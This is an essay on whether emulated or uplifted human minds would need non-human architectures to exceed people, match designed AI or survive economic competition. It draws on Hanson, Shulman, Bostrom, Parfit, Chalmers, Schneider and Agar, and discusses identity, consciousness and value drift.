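Hanson (2016) thinks engineers would find an emulated brain very hard to reorganise. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list message, he compared the task to inheriting dozens of old financial programs without their source code, the version that programmers write and can read. Someone with only the machine instructions would struggle to extract a clean, general design for a financial system. Even with source code, programmers have had limited success at making old software easy to change again.

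Rafal Smigrodzki, arguing with Hanson on the list, thought the comparison misleading. He argued that a brain's contents develop from a much smaller set of principles rather than being written by hand, so engineers might only have to understand the principles. He added that brains seem to have separable parts, since an implant with a few hundred electrodes can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still produce limb movements. Hanson answered that plenty of software also learns from data and would be just as hard to redesign, and that one example doesn't show brains to be more modular than most programs.

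Hanson seems right about the limb. Commands to move have to leave the brain somewhere, so they are easier to intercept than the process of noticing a promising idea.

The history of AI partly supports his view. Gizmodo once quoted his estimate that, at the rate of progress AI researchers reported, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. He said jobs were so hard to automate because people had inherited "a vast storehouse of tricks" that no small set of equations could replace. Language models have since learned a wide range of skills through training, without anyone writing the tricks down, so people can build capable systems without first understanding the human brain. But trained networks are very hard to redesign by hand, and developers who want a different architecture often train a new network from scratch, which isn't an option for someone who wants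 to remain the same person.

Emulated researchers might eventually overcome the difficulty. Shulman described how their work could speed up in a guest chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, and h the amount of hardware a project has. Let e be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

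ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here e depends on s because the researchers learn to run emulations with less computing. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals a tenth as long. If improvements quickly become harder to find, progress becomes very slow.

Many of the early gains would probably come from running the same brain with less computing, which would leave its architecture unchanged. But a project with millions of emulated neuroscientists would have a better chance of learning how to change that architecture.

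Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that uplifted minds would soon become non-human, but it doesn't show that they would do well if they stayed human. If survival requires a redesign and nobody can carry one out, human-derived minds would lose to designed AI.

### Exceeding people with a human architecture

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 10^12 would reach that level by chance, so the expected number among the 8 billion people now alive is less than 0.01. Such people would probably be more capable than anyone now living, and their brains would still have grown in the usual human way.

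His favoured method, choosing genetic variants before birth, would achieve less than half of this goal on current figures. He calculates that it would add 50 IQ points, or a little over 3.3 standard deviations.

Other methods on his list might suit an emulation better than a living person. One is to add connections between distant regions of a brain, or between two people's brains. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and tend to kill nearby neurons, while Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. In software, a connection is only an entry in memory, so engineers could add a million without harming any cells. But different people's brains probably store the same idea in different patterns of activity, so two connected brains would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. If they became very closely connected,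 it might be hard to describe them as two human minds.

Tools and organisation already extend what people can do. Benson-Tilsen's examples are mathematical proof, the printing press, search engines and git, which lets many programmers work on the same code. He thinks their benefits are limited because nobody can observe human thinking well enough to find and correct its faults. An emulation would be easier to inspect, though a complete record of its spikes might be as hard to interpret as the records Jonas and Kording made of the 6502 microprocessor.

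Given these possibilities, exceeding every human probably does not require a new architecture, at least if the measure is how much a mind gets done. A hundred copies of a good mathematician, running a thousand times faster than a biological brain and equipped with excellent tools, would probably prove more theorems than any living person.

The argument for a new architecture is stronger if the mind has to grasp ideas that no human could. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn calculus. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through a series of changes. In his example, better models of other minds might have led to language, and language to politics. Further changes might take a mind beyond human abilities.

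Yudkowsky also imagined creatures that evolved the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they had so many special cases that general addition would no longer have given them a reproductive advantage, and running them faster would not teach them arithmetic.

People, however, learn general addition and calculus with brains that evolved for neither. Nobody has identified an idea that a human mind could never learn, though people might not recognise one if they encountered it. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that differences between brains can matter enormously, but it does not show that a further structural change would help as much, or that such a change is the only way to improve.

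### Matching designed AI on the same computing

The least demanding emulation needs nearly 600 times as much arithmetic as the language model Beam, though the two do different work. Engineers would have to eliminate about 99.8% of the emulation's arithmetic to bring it down to Beam's level, and almost none of the original neuron-by-neuron model could remain.

The mind could stop being an emulation, with no simulated neurons, and still keep a human architecture. Programmers might work out what each brain region does and rewrite it efficiently, keeping the same kinds of memory, connections between regions and way of learning. If the rewritten mind needed Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, it would still use about 40 times as much arithmetic as Beam.

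Even after a perfect rewrite, the way humans learn could require extra computing. People who keep learning can't share one set of connection strengths, so they can't gain the efficiency that language models get from batching. To gain it, an uplifted mind would have to learn in a substantially different way, freezing most of what it knows and keeping new learning in a small separate store.

On hardware like today's, a mind therefore more plausibly needs a non-human structure to match the efficiency of designed AI than to surpass people. The efficiency argument would weaken if designed systems also began to learn continuously from each user, or if engineers found a much more efficient way to read memory.

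### Surviving the competition

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, described in 2004 how competition could eliminate human-like minds without anyone intending it. Uploaded people might outsource arithmetic to a specialised program, then outsource more and more of their thinking because standard modules do each job better, until there might be no conscious person left. In another of his scenarios, minds that spend time on play, art and friendship are outcompeted by minds that only work.

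Shulman's chapters in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate describe the same pressure among emulations. He imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who is an expert in one programming language. A new language arrives, and copies of Bob, who knows it, do the same work for less. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware for one worker rents for $100 a day. If an Alice can afford $101 and a Bob can afford $103, the owners will rent their machines to Bobs until no Alice has one. A slight difference in productivity can therefore displace the less productive copies completely.

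Both Alice and Bob are human, so the example doesn't show that competition favours non-human designs. But the hardware's owners would have no reason to care what kind of mind rents it. If a designed system could do Alice's job with a six-hundredth of the hardware, she would have to earn as much as 600 of those systems combined to keep her machine.

Trade can benefit even people who are worse at everything, because they can specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But it doesn't guarantee human-like minds an income high enough to pay for their hardware. They would be safer if they did some jobs much better than designed AI, or if customers wanted a human.

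Minds can also survive without jobs, for example if they own property or a government reserves machines for them. *The Age of Em* describes ems that retire to very slow speeds. Hanson expects this to cost little, but the retired ems would depend on the surrounding civilisation remaining stable.

Shulman doubts that property would protect its owners for long. Millions of Alices who expect to be deleted would have good reason to use politics or violence to take the owners' wealth. The owners would be secure only if the workers accepted their own deletion, and anyone who controlled such an obedient workforce could also use it to seize global power. Hanson thought such fears assumed war when ordinary competition was more likely. He expected emulation to displace competitors through lower costs, as other technologies have.

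Bostrom thought that preventing the loss of human-like minds might require a single authority able to restrain competition everywhere, which would bring its own dangers. Whether a mind must become non-human to survive therefore depends heavily on politics. With open bidding and a large efficiency gap, human-like minds would have to change or leave the market. With property or legal protection, some could survive. A company that only wanted the cheapest worker would have little reason to start from a person and redesign them.

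### One mind and two replacements

Suppose an emulated engineer wants to understand a machine with thousands of interacting parts. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, so she replaces her working memory with a digital store that holds 400.

The rest of her brain now has to cope with the new store. Suppose her synapses strengthen the link between any two things she holds in mind together. Four items form only 6 pairs, but the number of pairs among 400 items is

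400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800

Most of these links would be accidental, so her long-term memory could fill with false associations. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of failure. If a small working memory protects people's learning, that would also explain why people never evolved a much larger one.

She could use the store like a notebook, letting only a few items at a time reach the regions that learn. That would be safer, but the store would be little more than a tool. Instead, she changes her learning rule to keep only useful links. Like the rule that trains artificial networks, the new one adjusts every synapse to reduce one overall measure of error. She keeps her old memories at first, but now learns in a way that no human brain does.

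Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, would have asked how much of the engineer's psychology carries over. He thought that what matters in survival is direct links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and the overlapping chains they form over time. By this standard the new store does little damage, because she wakes up with the same past and the same plans. The new learning rule also does little damage on the first day, but she may start to change much faster. If 95% of her direct links last through each year, about 36% remain after 20 years. If only half last through each year, about one in a million remain. The chain from each day to the next is unbroken in both cases, but she has much less in common with her earlier self if she changes faster.

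Yudkowsky argues that making someone a hundred times more intelligent at once would effectively erase and replace them. On Parfit's view, a gradual change could have nearly the same result if few psychological connections to the original person survived. Parfit also used imaginary series of small changes to argue that there may be no exact point at which one person becomes another. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which the engineer's mind stops being human.

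The Australian philosopher David Chalmers has asked whether a mind like hers would still be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person still describes colours as vivid, because nothing that affects their speech has changed. If their experience were fading, they would be badly wrong about it while otherwise thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds implausible. He concludes that a system with the same functional organisation very probably has the same experience.

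That is a good argument that a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious. It does not cover the engineer's upgrades, because she chose them to work differently from the parts they replaced. If consciousness depends on organisation, the new store might change what her experience is like, though we have no special reason to expect it to end. A more drastic redesign could remove whatever consciousness depends on while leaving the mind able to talk about its feelings.

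Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, considers it an open question whether chips can support consciousness. She has suggested temporarily replacing a small part of a living person's brain with a chip and asking the person whether anything is missing from their experience. But if the chip did exactly the same job as the part it replaced, the person would report no difference whether or not their experience had changed, so their report would be weak evidence that chips can support consciousness.

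She also questions the common transhumanist view that a person is the pattern of information in their brain. If so, someone who changed the pattern radically might not survive. Supporters of the view have no agreed way to decide how much change is too much. The engineer's new learning rule raises this problem more sharply than her new memory, because it affects how the whole pattern develops.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but argues against raising human abilities far beyond their present limits, even if the person survives. He thinks much of what people value depends on having roughly human abilities. The engineer might find that problems she used to love had become trivial and that her old friends bored her. Agar's objection concerns how capable she becomes, so keeping a human architecture would not necessarily answer it. Children also lose interest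 in things they once loved, and few adults regret growing up. However, children can see roughly what their lives will be like from the adults around them, whereas the engineer would have no such examples.

Her values could also change. The new learning rule reduces one measure of error, which someone has to choose. If that measure is based on how well she solves engineering problems, habits that don't help, such as calling her sister, might slowly fade. She might not notice, because the same rule would also be changing what she cares about.

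Benson-Tilsen thinks altered values are a greater risk with emulation than with his other methods. Structures beneath the cortex are especially important to a person's values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modellers would need more research to reproduce them accurately. Builders who filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work could change someone's values before making any deliberate upgrade. Hanson is less worried, and told Horgan that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, including some that no longer serve a purpose.

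Competition could still change which values are common, even if every em had a human brain and no individual em changed. Hanson expects the most productive people to supply most of the copies, so typical ems would be workaholics who might work 12 hours a day.

The engineer could keep a saved copy from before her first upgrade, wake it now and then, and ask whether it approves of what she has become. Asking last month's version would be less useful, because many small changes could each seem acceptable and still add up to something the original would have rejected. The copy's disapproval would not prove that she had gone wrong, since people's values often change with age and many are glad of it. The copy might also be unable to follow her reasons, because it could hold only four of her 400 items in mind.
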